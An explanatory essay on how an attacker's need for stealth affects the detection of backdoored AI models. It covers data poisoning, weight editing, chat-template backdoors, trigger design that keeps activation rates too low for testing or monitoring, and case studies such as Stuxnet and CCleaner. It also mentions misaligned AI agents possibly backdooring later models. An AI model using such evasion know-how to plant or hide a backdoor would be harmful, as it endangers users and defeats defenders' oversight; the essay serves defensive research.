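# How an attacker's need for stealth affects whether backdoored AI models can be detected

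## Backdoored models and long-running state hacking groups

A backdoored AI model is one that someone has deliberately altered to behave in a hidden way under conditions the attacker chose. Otherwise, it works like a clean model. The term comes from computer security, where a backdoor is a concealed way into a system that bypasses its normal protections. Hacking groups that work for states use such backdoors and want to keep their access for months or years, so they have reason to use it sparingly. An attacker who plants a backdoor in an AI model may have the same reason. This affects detection because an ordinary test can only reveal behaviour that occurs during the test.

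### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), a large model can have billions or even trillions of weights, and researchers don't know how to choose good values in advance, so they start with random ones and let training adjust them.

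The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model an immense number of examples, many from the public internet, over weeks or months. This gives the model broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine it for particular uses. They may train it further on examples from one field, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs they like and penalises it for outputs they do not. A coding assistant learns programming languages mainly in pre-training, and much of how to respond to requests in post-training.

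A backdoored model is hard to inspect. If a programmer hides an instruction in ordinary software to misbehave for one customer, a reviewer can in principle find and read it in the code. In a model, the same behaviour may be spread over many weights, each of which means little by itself. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Researchers have begun to work out how models represent some concepts and carry out some simple tasks, but they cannot yet read all of a model's weights and say what it will do.

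### Triggers, payloads and activation rates

A backdoored coding assistant might write sound code for everyone except one bank. When the files it is working on contain the bank's name, it sometimes leaves a subtle flaw in the code that checks passwords. The bank's name is the trigger, the input or situation that sets off the hidden behaviour. The flawed code is the payload, which is whatever the model does once triggered. The activation rate is the share of real uses in which the payload runs. If one request in 100,000 comes from the bank and the assistant spoils one in twenty of those, the activation rate is one in two million. A tester who sent 10,000 typical requests would almost certainly see nothing wrong, and a tester who never included the bank's name would not see the flaw no matter how many requests they sent.

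*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) describes another form of payload. The model summarises code for human reviewers and, when the trigger is present, gives unsafe code a harmless-looking description. The reviewers then approve the code themselves.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, opens with a much larger version of the bank example. In this invented scenario, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of a leading coding agent so that it writes exploitable bugs whenever it detects signs of American software. The bugs are rare enough to pass for the usual errors in AI-written code, and the developer takes nine months to discover them. Banerjee and Aarne add that a trigger as broad as "American software" might activate so often that the developer's own tests would expose it. The officers could instead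 require a secret phrase, which spies inside chosen organisations would insert into files there, or two conditions at once, such as American code and a particular company's name. Either change would make the backdoor activate less often and so make it harder to find by testing.

Existing models already make enough mistakes that such bugs could pass for ordinary ones. The security company CrowdStrike found in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when its instructions contained no trigger words. The rate rose to 27% when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. A backdoor could produce this pattern, but CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do this, and a commentary in Lawfare suggests that CrowdStrike may have picked out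 its most striking results. A higher rate of flaws for one kind of customer is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that anyone intended it.

### Ways to plant a backdoor

The best-studied method is data poisoning, which means adding or changing training data to teach the model a behaviour the attacker wants. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes poisoning that damages a model's performance overall from poisoning that affects only a small set of inputs. Overall damage usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, but a backdoor affects so few inputs that those figures stay mostly unchanged.

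An attacker can poison public training data without any access to the AI company, by putting the right text where the company will collect it. NIST notes that even someone with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives the company's filters or has the intended effect on the model. Inside access can still help with this, and the officers in their scenario first break into the company to study its filters.

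Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes an insider or an intruder, who can see how the filters work and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies also vet this data less strictly than text from the internet. But outsiders could poison it too. Some companies train on users' ratings of answers, which attackers could manipulate by approving bad answers in bulk. Souly and colleagues point out that developers also buy data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

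Attackers can also edit the weights of a finished model instead of tampering with its training data. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) notes that such editing needs only a handful of samples, little computing power and no access to the original training. The attacker must still be able to change the weights, which requires inside access if a company keeps the model on its own servers. Anyone can download and edit a copy of an open-weight model. Banerjee and Aarne give weight tampering a low priority because it leaves obvious marks, but their examples, setting weights to zero and adding random noise to them, are crude. A careful edit that preserves normal performance would not necessarily leave the same marks.

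Finally, an attacker can train a poisoned model separately and replace the genuine model's file with it. Doing this on a developer's own servers again requires inside access, and Banerjee and Aarne take the threat seriously. The attacker may not need inside access if the model is open-weight. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes how third parties routinely compress, repackage and republish these models, so a user may download a file that several unknown parties have handled. The download can also include a chat template, a small piece of code that formats the conversation before the model receives it, and an attacker can put a backdoor there without changing the weights. Security specialists call this kind of attack a supply-chain compromise because it reaches victims through software, data or models they trust.

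### Advanced persistent threats

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled, well-funded group, usually state-backed, that keeps covert access to chosen targets over a long time. According to NIST's glossary, such a group also adapts to defenders' efforts to resist it. It may want to steal information or disrupt an organisation, or only to position itself to do so later, so it can value access it has not yet used.

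*A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,509 public reports from 2014 to 2023 and found that attackers most often got into systems with malicious documents and spear phishing, the sending of deceptive messages to carefully selected people. Only 13.5% of the incidents involved a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw with no fix yet available. Once inside, the attackers secure a foothold, for example by scheduling their program to start again at set times, and open a channel for sending it orders. They then survey the machines they have reached and select the ones that interest them. Collecting information about the infected system was the third most common technique in the reports that listed techniques by a standard code. The attackers copy out documents or interfere with equipment only after this survey. They hide their activity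 throughout the operation, and scrambled files and programs disguised as legitimate ones are both among the ten most common techniques.

Of the 235 campaigns for which Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues had dates, about half lasted 137 days or less. The longest, Project Sauron, ran for 1,766 days, or nearly five years. The data include only campaigns that someone discovered and reported, so the true durations could well be longer. In a post on sabotage, Banerjee warns of survivorship bias, since the public never hears of the most successful covert operations.

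Criminals who want quick money behave differently. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the year's investigations by the security company Mandiant, Kutscher (2026) describes criminal groups as aiming for immediate impact and espionage groups as aiming for extreme persistence. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its discovery, of 14 days for all the intrusions it investigated in 2025 and 122 days for espionage. In ransomware cases, criminals typically lock up a victim's files and have to reveal themselves to demand payment, and the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers 44% of the time. The two kinds of group sometimes overlap, though. Lazarus, the most active group in the data of Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues, reportedly works for North Korea and also steals cryptocurrency.

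A backdoored model would combine most parts of an APT operation. By poisoning a widely used model, an attacker gains entry and a foothold at all its customers at once. The trigger selects the targets, the payload carries out the attack, and the model's normal behaviour towards everyone else conceals it. After an ordinary intrusion, investigators look for the channel the attacker used to send orders, but the bank's coding assistant would not need one.

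### Who would backdoor a model

Banerjee and Aarne profile four kinds of attacker and compare how each might get in and what would follow if someone caught them.

| Attacker | Likely way in | Consequences if caught | Banerjee and Aarne's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Network intrusion, recruited insiders, supply-chain compromise | Diplomatic costs, possible sanctions, retaliation | Most likely |
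| Insiders at AI companies | Their normal access to training systems and data | Criminal prosecution, civil liability | Moderately likely |
| Terrorist organisations | Crude poisoning of public data | Military retaliation or prosecution | Moderately likely to try, less likely than states to succeed |
| Misaligned AI agents, whose goals differ from what their developers intended | Access to the training of later models | Retraining, modification or decommissioning | Probably not yet capable, but may be soon |

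States are the first attackers to consider because they have strong strategic motives, large budgets and a record of comparable operations, such as the Triton malware, which targeted industrial control systems. Coding agents give them a further motive, because one subverted agent could weaken software across a whole economy, whereas conventional hacking takes separate effort for each target. States are restrained mainly by the risk that someone will trace the attack back to them. They face diplomatic consequences only after discovery, so they have a strong interest in staying hidden.

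The insider category overlaps with this one, since intelligence services recruit employees. Banerjee and Aarne also single out executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. An executive might want a model with a secret loyalty, which is a planted, undisclosed tendency to serve a particular person or organisation. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also lists company executives, alongside hostile states, as possible beneficiaries.

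Banerjee and Aarne do not count criminals among the main candidates, because a backdoored model would earn them little compared with ransomware or stealing a model's weights, and because the attack takes too much skill for the reward. They do consider one profitable scheme, in which an attacker biases the models that investment firms rely on and buys the favoured shares beforehand. They think it would fail because of regulatory scrutiny and because it is hard to predict how far a model sways actual trades. The argument about skill is weaker than the one about money, because weight editing already takes few resources and Banerjee and Aarne themselves expect AI tools to put advanced attacks within reach of moderately skilled people.

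The ranking is based on motives and on what these actors have done with conventional malware, because Banerjee and Aarne cite no case of a state backdooring a model. Their one real example is the work of an individual, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. In 2025 Pliny placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, which let users get past the resulting model's safety guardrails. Pliny co-wrote an account of the attack, so nobody had to detect it. A state is unlikely to publicize its own attack, so the lack of known state cases is weak evidence that there are none.

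If stealth makes attackers act rarely, some kinds of detection may suffer more than others. A black-box audit, which tests a model only through its inputs and outputs, succeeds only if the auditor happens to try the trigger, and Banerjee and Aarne think such audits are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors. People who monitor a model in use can draw on far more activity than any tester could generate, but they have to recognise the payload on one of the few occasions when it runs. A white-box audit also examines the model's weights and its internal activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. This kind of audit may find a backdoor before the payload has ever run, as may checks on training data and model files, but the auditor has to pick out a small alteration among billions of numbers.

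## Why an attacker who must stay hidden acts rarely

Each time an attacker uses a backdoor, someone may notice. If someone does, the attacker loses the backdoor and any later gains from it, and may also face retaliation or prosecution. A patient attacker therefore passes up many targets it could reach.

### When one use is worth the risk

Let v be the gain from using the backdoor once, d the chance that this use exposes it, V the value of keeping the access, and L the penalty that follows discovery. An attacker who holds back keeps V. One who acts gains v, keeps V with probability 1 − d and pays L with probability d, which comes to v + (1 − d)V − dL. Acting is the better choice only if this total exceeds V, which simplifies to:

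v > d(V + L)

Suppose an intelligence service has backdoored a coding assistant and values its future access to ten of the assistant's customers at $5 million each, so V is $50 million. The service estimates that discovery would cost it another $10 million and that each use has a 5% chance of exposing the backdoor. The threshold is then 5% of $60 million, or $3 million. If attacking one customer today would bring in $2 million, the service should not attack, even though the attack has a 95% chance of going undetected.

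| Situation | d | V | L | Smallest gain worth the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | $50 million | $10 million | $3 million |
| Payload is easier to notice | 20% | $50 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| Forty customers instead of ten | 5% | $200 million | $10 million | $10.5 million |
| Harsher penalty | 5% | $50 million | $100 million | $7.5 million |
| Access is about to end anyway | 5% | $0 | $10 million | $0.5 million |

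The risk also builds up with repetition. If each use carries a 5% chance of exposure, the service has roughly an even chance of being exposed within 14 uses and a 90% chance within 45. The service can lower d by choosing targets with weak defences or by making the payload subtler, but it cannot use the backdoor freely unless d is close to zero.

Prices for conventional hacking tools give a rough idea of what attackers stand to lose. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, cite a 2024 report that the exploit buyer Crowdfense was offering $5 million to $7 million for a zero-day exploit for iPhones. Buyers pay the most for tools that are exclusive, reliable and hard to detect. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that states, which own a limited number of these tools, may be unwilling to use them on low-priority targets.

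### Axelrod and Iliev's model of timing

The rule above assumes that unused access lasts forever. In practice, someone else may find the flaw, or the target may replace the software. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) includes this risk in a mathematical model of when to use a "cyber resource", its term for any way of exploiting a weakness in a target's computers.

They define two probabilities. Stealth (S) is the chance that the resource will still work in the next period, say a year later, if its owner uses it now. Persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work if the owner does not use it. The stakes (s) are what the owner could gain by acting today. The owner knows today's stakes but knows only how likely various stakes are in future. The best policy is to choose a threshold T and act whenever the stakes reach it. If G(T) is the average gain on those occasions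 and w is a discount for having to wait (Axelrod and Iliev use 0.9 a year), then the value of the resource is:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

The first part covers the years in which the owner acts, and the second covers the years in which the owner waits. Solving for V gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with an example in which a die roll sets the stakes each year. With a Persistence of 0.8 and a Stealth of 0.4, the owner does best by acting on a roll of 3 or higher, which makes the resource worth 5.77. Always acting lowers its value to 5.47, and waiting for a 6 lowers it to 2.94. If Persistence is only 0.1, the owner should act whatever the stakes, because the resource will probably be gone by next year even if it isn't used.

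Stealth has the opposite effect. If it rises from 0.4 to 0.7 while Persistence stays at 0.8, the owner should again act every year, since acting adds little risk. The formula implies that the owner should act when the stakes exceed w(P − S)V. P − S is the extra risk from acting, so it corresponds to d in the simpler rule. The formula has no separate symbol for the penalty L because Axelrod and Iliev subtract such losses from the gains.

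Patience is also more worthwhile when a few occasions matter far more than the rest, which Axelrod and Iliev think is true of international affairs. With a Persistence of 1.0 and a Stealth of 0.5, the owner should act on the top three of the die's six faces. If the faces are instead worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner should act only on the top two, by the same formula.

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to real cases. They judge that Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, had low Persistence, good Stealth and high stakes, all of which favoured early use. Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco reached 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed promptly and cleaned up within four days. Mistakes in the program suggested haste, which they attribute to Iran's wish to show that it was not passive after Stuxnet. They suggest that the Chinese military may have spied on American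 companies so routinely, despite modest stakes, because it expected its methods to stop working soon or some victims not to notice for years.

Their fourth case is a trade cutoff that did not involve computers. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and China halted its rare earth exports, which made up 97% of the world's total. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for a more important dispute, because it could not hide the cutoff and its hold on the market could have lasted for years if left unused.

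These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because Axelrod and Iliev had no independent measurements of Stealth, Persistence or stakes and inferred them partly from what the attackers did. They treat the one case that does not fit as a mistake by China, and either low Persistence or high Stealth could explain the Chinese espionage. The model is more useful for predicting which way a change in circumstances should push an attacker.

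The argument for acting rarely also needs adjusting for backdoored AI models. Someone with an ordinary exploit can look at the stakes each day before deciding whether to use it. An attacker who chooses a bank's name as the trigger has to decide in advance, because the payload will run whenever the name appears, even on days when the gain is small. With a secret phrase as the trigger, the attacker can wait for a rare, valuable occasion to supply it.

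### How long secret vulnerabilities survive

How long secret flaws persist is hard to measure because their owners rarely share records. For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group of vulnerability researchers. The data covered 2002 to 2016, and more than half of the flaws were still publicly unknown at the end of that period.

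Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit and the flaw behind it survive for an average of 6.9 years after the flaw is first discovered, though the average could plausibly be between 5.39 and 8.84 years. Individual lifetimes varied much more, with a quarter lasting no more than 1.51 years and another quarter lasting more than 9.5. No characteristic of a flaw, such as the type of software it affected, reliably predicted how long it would last.

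They also found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years. The annual figure alone implies a Persistence of about 0.94. An average life of 6.9 years implies about 0.87 if the risk stays constant. In the die example, patience is the better choice at either value.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the dataset is small and may be unusual. The dataset also records when flaws became public, so it cannot show how often a rival intelligence service found one and kept quiet. A later RAND study by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, found shorter lifespans. In the two software categories where flaws lasted longest, they averaged 1,115 and 1,078 days, or about three years. But Tierney and colleagues counted from the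 last major software update before someone discovered the flaw, and many flaws may be older. Their data also leave out flaws that remain secret, because they include only those that vendors eventually patched.

All of these figures predate AI systems that find software flaws in bulk. Axelrod and Iliev cite just over 400 serious problems found in the Firefox browser in the three years from 2009 to 2012. According to Pesoli and colleagues, the browser's developer, Mozilla, fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026 alone, many of which an Anthropic model had found. Different people now also find the same flaws more often. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba estimates that maybe a third of its valid security bugs are reported more than once. This estimate counts duplicates among reported bugs, while RAND's 5.7% is the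 yearly risk to a secret one, so the two are not comparable. The estimate does suggest, however, that Persistence is falling.

Axelrod and Iliev's model implies that attackers should respond by using their exploits sooner and for smaller gains. d'Antoine (2026), who runs an offensive security research company, gives the same advice in *Introducing the Half-Day*. d'Antoine argues that researchers who find a flaw in heavily studied software should now assume that competitors, adversaries and the software's maker will find it very soon afterwards, but gives no measured lifetimes.

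A backdoor in an AI model may not be affected in the same way, because AI tools find ordinary flaws largely by reading and testing code, and nobody can yet read a model's weights like that. But a developer could still remove a backdoor by accident when retraining or retiring the model, just as Ablon and Bogart describe programmers revising code and removing flaws they didn't know were there. An attacker who expects a new version within months has less reason to wait than one whose flaw is expected to last seven years.

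### How many tests a defender needs

Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate p, and a tester runs n independent tests. The chance that all of them look normal is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance, the tester needs about 3/p tests, or about 300,000 for a payload that runs once in 100,000 requests. With 10,000 tests, the chance is less than 10%.

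This assumes that the tester recognises the payload on sight. If they notice only one in ten subtle coding flaws, they need ten times as many tests, which is three million.

More importantly, p must be the rate during the tests, which may be unrelated to the rate in real use. If the trigger never occurs in the tests, p and the chance of detection are both zero, however large n is. Minor variations on the same few prompts don't help much either, because they are not independent samples of what users do.

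The coding assistant from the earlier example spoils one in twenty of the bank's requests, but its backdoor activates on only one in two million requests overall. A tester who samples typical requests needs about six million of them, while one who puts the bank's name in every test needs only 59. Defenders can therefore gain far more by guessing which customers an attacker would care about than by running more tests. Guessing does not work when the trigger is a long random phrase, and it becomes much harder when the backdoor requires two conditions at once.

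### What heavy use gives away

A backdoor can activate too rarely for testers to detect and still cause many incidents. If a model handles a billion requests a day and the payload runs on one in 100,000, it runs 10,000 times a day. If the provider keeps records, investigators can later study each of these runs.

The same calculation then applies to the attacker as to the tester. Suppose each incident has a one-in-a-million chance of making someone suspicious enough to uncover the backdoor. The chance of exposure passes 50% after about ten weeks and reaches 95% after 300 days, or about three million incidents. At this volume, the assistant that targets the bank would produce 500 flawed answers a day, all in one company's code, where reviewers might well notice a pattern.

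To stay hidden in a heavily used model, an attacker therefore has to limit the number of incidents as well as the rate. A secret phrase that spies use twenty times a year would activate the payload about once in 18 billion requests. Random testing could not find such a backdoor, and a year of records would contain only twenty examples of its use. There may be no central records if customers run an open-weight model on their own computers.

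A single detected attack can still be enough to expose others, because all the victims share the same implant. Once investigators work out what triggered the payload in one case, they can use that trigger as an indicator of compromise, searching other customers' records for it to find more victims. They can also test the model with the trigger repeatedly to study how it behaves, and the developer can withdraw the model from everyone.

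This raises the threshold for attacking any one customer. With forty customers worth $5 million each, the intelligence service risks $200 million of future access every time it uses the shared backdoor, and needs a gain of at least $10.5 million. If it had a separate, unconnected implant at each customer, it would risk only $5 million of access plus the same penalty, and the threshold would be $750,000. Backdooring one widely used model saves the attacker from having to break into forty organisations, but gives it a stronger reason not to attack most of them.

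An attacker would not necessarily lose everything if discovered. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the victims have to treat every system they updated in the nine months before the discovery as unsafe. Withdrawing the agent does not repair the code it has already written, and until the victims replace that code, the attacker can still exploit flaws that nobody has found. An attacker whose payload leaves lasting damage therefore loses less by being discovered and has less reason to act rarely.

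### Attackers with less reason to hide

Some attackers gain nothing by waiting. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who exploit stolen credit card data. The stakes for them are much the same every year and they may lose access, so they should use it as soon and for as long as possible. The same applies to a terrorist group that simply wants to cause harm. A usually patient attacker may also stop waiting when access is about to end. If the intelligence service learns that the developer will retire the coding assistant next month, its threshold falls from $3 million towards $500,000, and it may attack customers it had previously spared.

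The penalty for being discovered, L, also matters. Axelrod and Iliev observe that states routinely deny spying and other states treat the denials as a polite fiction. A government that expects little more than a diplomatic complaint has a small L, and can accept frequent discovery as long as it has other ways in. In peacetime, sabotage usually carries a higher penalty than spying.

In war, the gain from disabling an enemy's systems may be enormous, and retaliation is less of a deterrent to a country that is already fighting. An attacker might leave a backdoor unused for years and then activate it everywhere on the same day. Until then, even perfect records of the model's behaviour would contain no trace of the payload. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low. Only checks on the model itself, or on how it was made, could expose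 such a backdoor before the attack.

Other attackers may act often but make each act deniable, like the officers in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, whose planted bugs look like ordinary ones. A reviewer who finds one of these bugs still has little evidence of a backdoor, so d is small for each use. L is also smaller, because the victim may be unable to prove that the flaw was intentional.

Such an attacker could even skip the trigger and slightly raise the error rate for everyone. CrowdStrike found that 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable in its tests. If an attacker raised that share to 20%, a tester would need about 25,000 answers each from the altered model and a clean one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most developers have no copy that they know to be clean, and even a real difference could have an innocent cause. This approach gives the attacker less control,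 because a reviewer may fix the flaw as a routine bug or another attacker may exploit it first.

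## Stuxnet, CCleaner and SolarWinds: many machines infected, few attacked

Stuxnet, CCleaner and SolarWinds were hacking operations that infected far more machines than they attacked. Their malware did very little on most machines and delivered its payload only to chosen targets. The attackers chose those targets in different ways, which affected how long each operation stayed hidden and what eventually exposed it.

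### Stuxnet's search for one uranium plant

Stuxnet was a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) built to damage the uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Small industrial computers called controllers ran the plant's machinery, and engineers programmed them from Windows computers using Siemens's Step 7 software. Stuxnet infected the Windows computers to reach the controllers.

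Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* describes the checks in the versions that spread in 2009 and 2010. Stuxnet looked for one model of controller, the Siemens S7-315-2, connected to at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors. The converters had to be made by Vacon, a Finnish company, or Fararo Paya, an Iranian one. If they were, Stuxnet watched the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and let normal operation resume. About 27 days later it cut the frequency to 2 hertz and brought it back up, which took 50 minutes in all. It kept alternating between these two attacks.

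On this schedule the payload ran for 65 minutes in every 53 days, or less than 0.1% of the time, even on a controller that met all the conditions. An engineer who checked the motors at a random moment would almost certainly have found them running normally. Reading the controller's program would not have revealed Stuxnet's code either, because Stuxnet replaced the part of Step 7 that communicates with the controller, and the replacement left that code out of what it showed the engineer.

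An earlier version of Stuxnet was even more selective. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that this version targeted a larger controller, the S7-417, which operated the valves on the centrifuges. It read the labels that engineers had given to each device in their Step 7 project. A valve labelled PV-A21-8-160, for example, belonged to centrifuge 160 in module A21's cascade 8, a group of connected centrifuges. The labels had to fit cascades of 164 centrifuges in 15 stages and modules numbered A21 to A28, which matches what outsiders know of Natanz. Stuxnet then waited until the plant was running steadily. Among other conditions, at least one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297.

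This version also showed false readings to the operators. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then closed valves so that gas built up in the centrifuges, and replayed the recording in a loop while the pressure rose. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the control room's screens and automatic alarms would both have received the recorded values. He found that the later versions used a simpler method, though many accounts say they also replayed recordings. These versions suspended the controller's normal program during the attack, so the speeds stored in its memory stopped updating and any screen that displayed them would have shown the last normal values. Langner thinks experienced engineers would eventually have noticed that the program stopped for up to an hour, or heard the centrifuges slow down.

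Langner also argues that the makers of the earlier version avoided destroying many centrifuges at once because Iranian engineers would have examined the wreckage and found the cause fairly easily. Centrifuges that wore out early looked like the breakdowns the plant already had. Mass destruction would not have achieved much more, because in the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock. McDonald and colleagues, however, found that the attackers expected the pressure to reach five times its normal level, which could have caused serious damage.

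### How Stuxnet spread and who noticed

The earlier version spread only through infected Step 7 project files, so it mostly stayed among people who worked with Siemens controllers. The later versions copied themselves through USB sticks and local networks, using Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed, and stolen digital certificates made them look like legitimate software. Langner infers that the attackers could no longer reach the engineers' computers directly and needed the worm to get there by spreading on its own. Contractors who worked at Natanz then probably carried it to their other clients.

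By September 29, 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, roughly 60% of them in Iran. The count includes only machines that could reach the worm's control servers, so the real number was probably higher. The worm recorded each computer it passed through, and Symantec used the records in its samples to trace 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran.

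Stuxnet was discovered after a customer in Iran complained that its computers kept failing and restarting. In *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (Kaspersky, 2011), Sergey Ulasen recalls that the customer contacted VirusBlokAda, the small Belarusian antivirus company where he then worked, and that he first suspected a conflict between ordinary programs. When freshly installed computers on the same network showed the same fault, he concluded that malware was responsible. VirusBlokAda reported the worm on June 17, 2010, almost a year after the first infection that Symantec could date. Nobody had yet connected it with centrifuges, and Symantec did not describe the code hidden on the controllers until August.

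Security companies could have studied the earlier version from November 2007, when someone submitted a copy to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files with many antivirus products. But the copy was of little use to researchers who did not know what the implant was designed to look for, and nobody understood what it was until years later. Langner says that working it out in 2007 would have taken an analyst extreme effort, and that it might never have been discovered without the conspicuous later versions.

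Nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet attacked. Langner notes that the plant's problems in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. Brookings' *Russia's Top Cyber Sleuth Foils US Spies, Helps Kremlin Pals* gives a second-hand figure of nearly a thousand wrecked centrifuges. Langner's description of the plant allows a rough upper limit on the number of controllers. One S7-315 controller ran each cascade of 164 centrifuges, so 4,000 working centrifuges needed about 24 controllers. Even if Stuxnet attacked all of them, it attacked only about one controller for every 4,000 computers it infected.

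### CCleaner and a list of companies

CCleaner is a free program that removes unneeded files from PCs. In 2017 attackers broke into its maker, Piriform, and put a backdoor into the program during the build, the automatic process that turns source code into a finished product. The antivirus company Avast bought Piriform that July without knowing about the intrusion. Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* dates the malware's arrival on the build server to between March 11 and July 4. Piriform released the altered version on August 15, and 2.27 million users installed it.

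The backdoor sent each computer's name and lists of its installed and running programs to the attackers' server. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, obtained files from that server and found the code that picked the victims. The code compared each computer with lists of company network names, internet addresses and individual machines. The server sent a follow-up program only to the computers this code selected. The company names belonged to large technology firms, including Cisco.

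The attackers revised the list during the attack. Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* (2017) reports signs in the server's logs that they chose new targets based on which companies' computers were contacting the server. The two companies with the most affected machines were not on the list when the server went offline. Avast thinks the attackers removed them after delivering the follow-up program. Once an attacker has access to a company, infecting more of its machines gains too little to justify the added risk.

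Talos at first had records for only four days because the attackers' database had crashed on September 10. In that time, more than 700,000 computers had contacted the server, and 20 had received the follow-up program. Avast later found a backup with records going back to August 18, which raised the totals to 1,646,536 computers and 40 recipients. The follow-up program reached 0.0018% of all machines with the altered version. The true figure could be slightly higher because the records still have a gap of 40 hours. Avast points out that a company whose computer received the program did not necessarily lose control of its network.

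Security companies detected the CCleaner attack through the part that ran on every infected machine. Gorelik (2017), in *Morphisec Discovers CCleaner Backdoor Saving Millions of Avast Users*, writes that Morphisec's security software blocked malicious CCleaner installations at its customers on August 20 and 21. Morphisec began investigating on September 11, when some of those customers shared their logs, and warned Avast the next day. Cisco Talos (2017) found the backdoor separately and contacted Avast soon afterwards. Neither company had seen the follow-up program yet.

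About 30% of CCleaner users also ran Avast's security software. Avast's *Update to the CCleaner 5.33.6162 Security Incident* (2017) says that data from those machines led the company to believe, wrongly, that the follow-up program had never run. If the 40 recipients had been a random selection of users, about 12 of them would have been in Avast's sample, and the chance of it containing none would have been less than one in a million. But the attackers had picked computers inside large companies, which may seldom have used Avast's products. Some recipients may also have been in the sample without Avast recognising what it saw. Either way, data from hundreds of thousands of ordinary users was little help in detecting an attack on a few chosen machines.

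### The ASUS updater and a list of hardware addresses

In 2018 attackers tampered with ASUS Live Update, a program that comes with most ASUS computers and updates their software. They signed the altered updater with genuine ASUS certificates and distributed it from the company's own servers. *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), a report by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, says that the attack ran from June to November and that Kaspersky discovered it in January 2019.

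The ASUS attackers put their target list in the updater itself, whereas the CCleaner attackers kept theirs on a server. The updater recognized targets by MAC address, a number that identifies a computer's network adapter. According to Kaspersky, it hashed each address, scrambling it in a way that is hard to reverse, and compared the result with a built-in table. One variant's table held 55 hashes. If the updater found a match, it downloaded another program from the attackers. F-Secure's *A Hammer Lurking In The Shadows* notes that on other computers the updater created or updated at most one small file.

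The attackers must therefore have known their targets' MAC addresses in advance. But they did not have to collect information from hundreds of thousands of computers, as the CCleaner attackers did, and most infected machines did not need to contact them.

The hashes hid the targets only briefly. A MAC address is short, and its first half usually identifies the manufacturer, so a researcher can try possible addresses until the hashes match. Kaspersky recovered more than 600 addresses from over 200 samples of the updater. The makers of Gauss, an earlier espionage program, protected their target's identity much better. But the ASUS attackers did hide their payload, because the server that supplied it was already offline when researchers tried to download it.

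Kaspersky found that 57,000 of its own users had installed the altered updater and estimated that the total might exceed a million. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, put the total at around 500,000. The number of computers actually attacked is unknown. It could be lower than the number of listed addresses, because some of the listed machines may never have installed the altered updater. It could also be higher, because some addresses matched more than one computer. Kaspersky's *ShadowHammer* notes that at least one address belonged to a virtual network adapter and was the same for every user of that product. Some versions of the updater listed addresses in pairs, possibly to avoid attacking the wrong computers when an address was shared.

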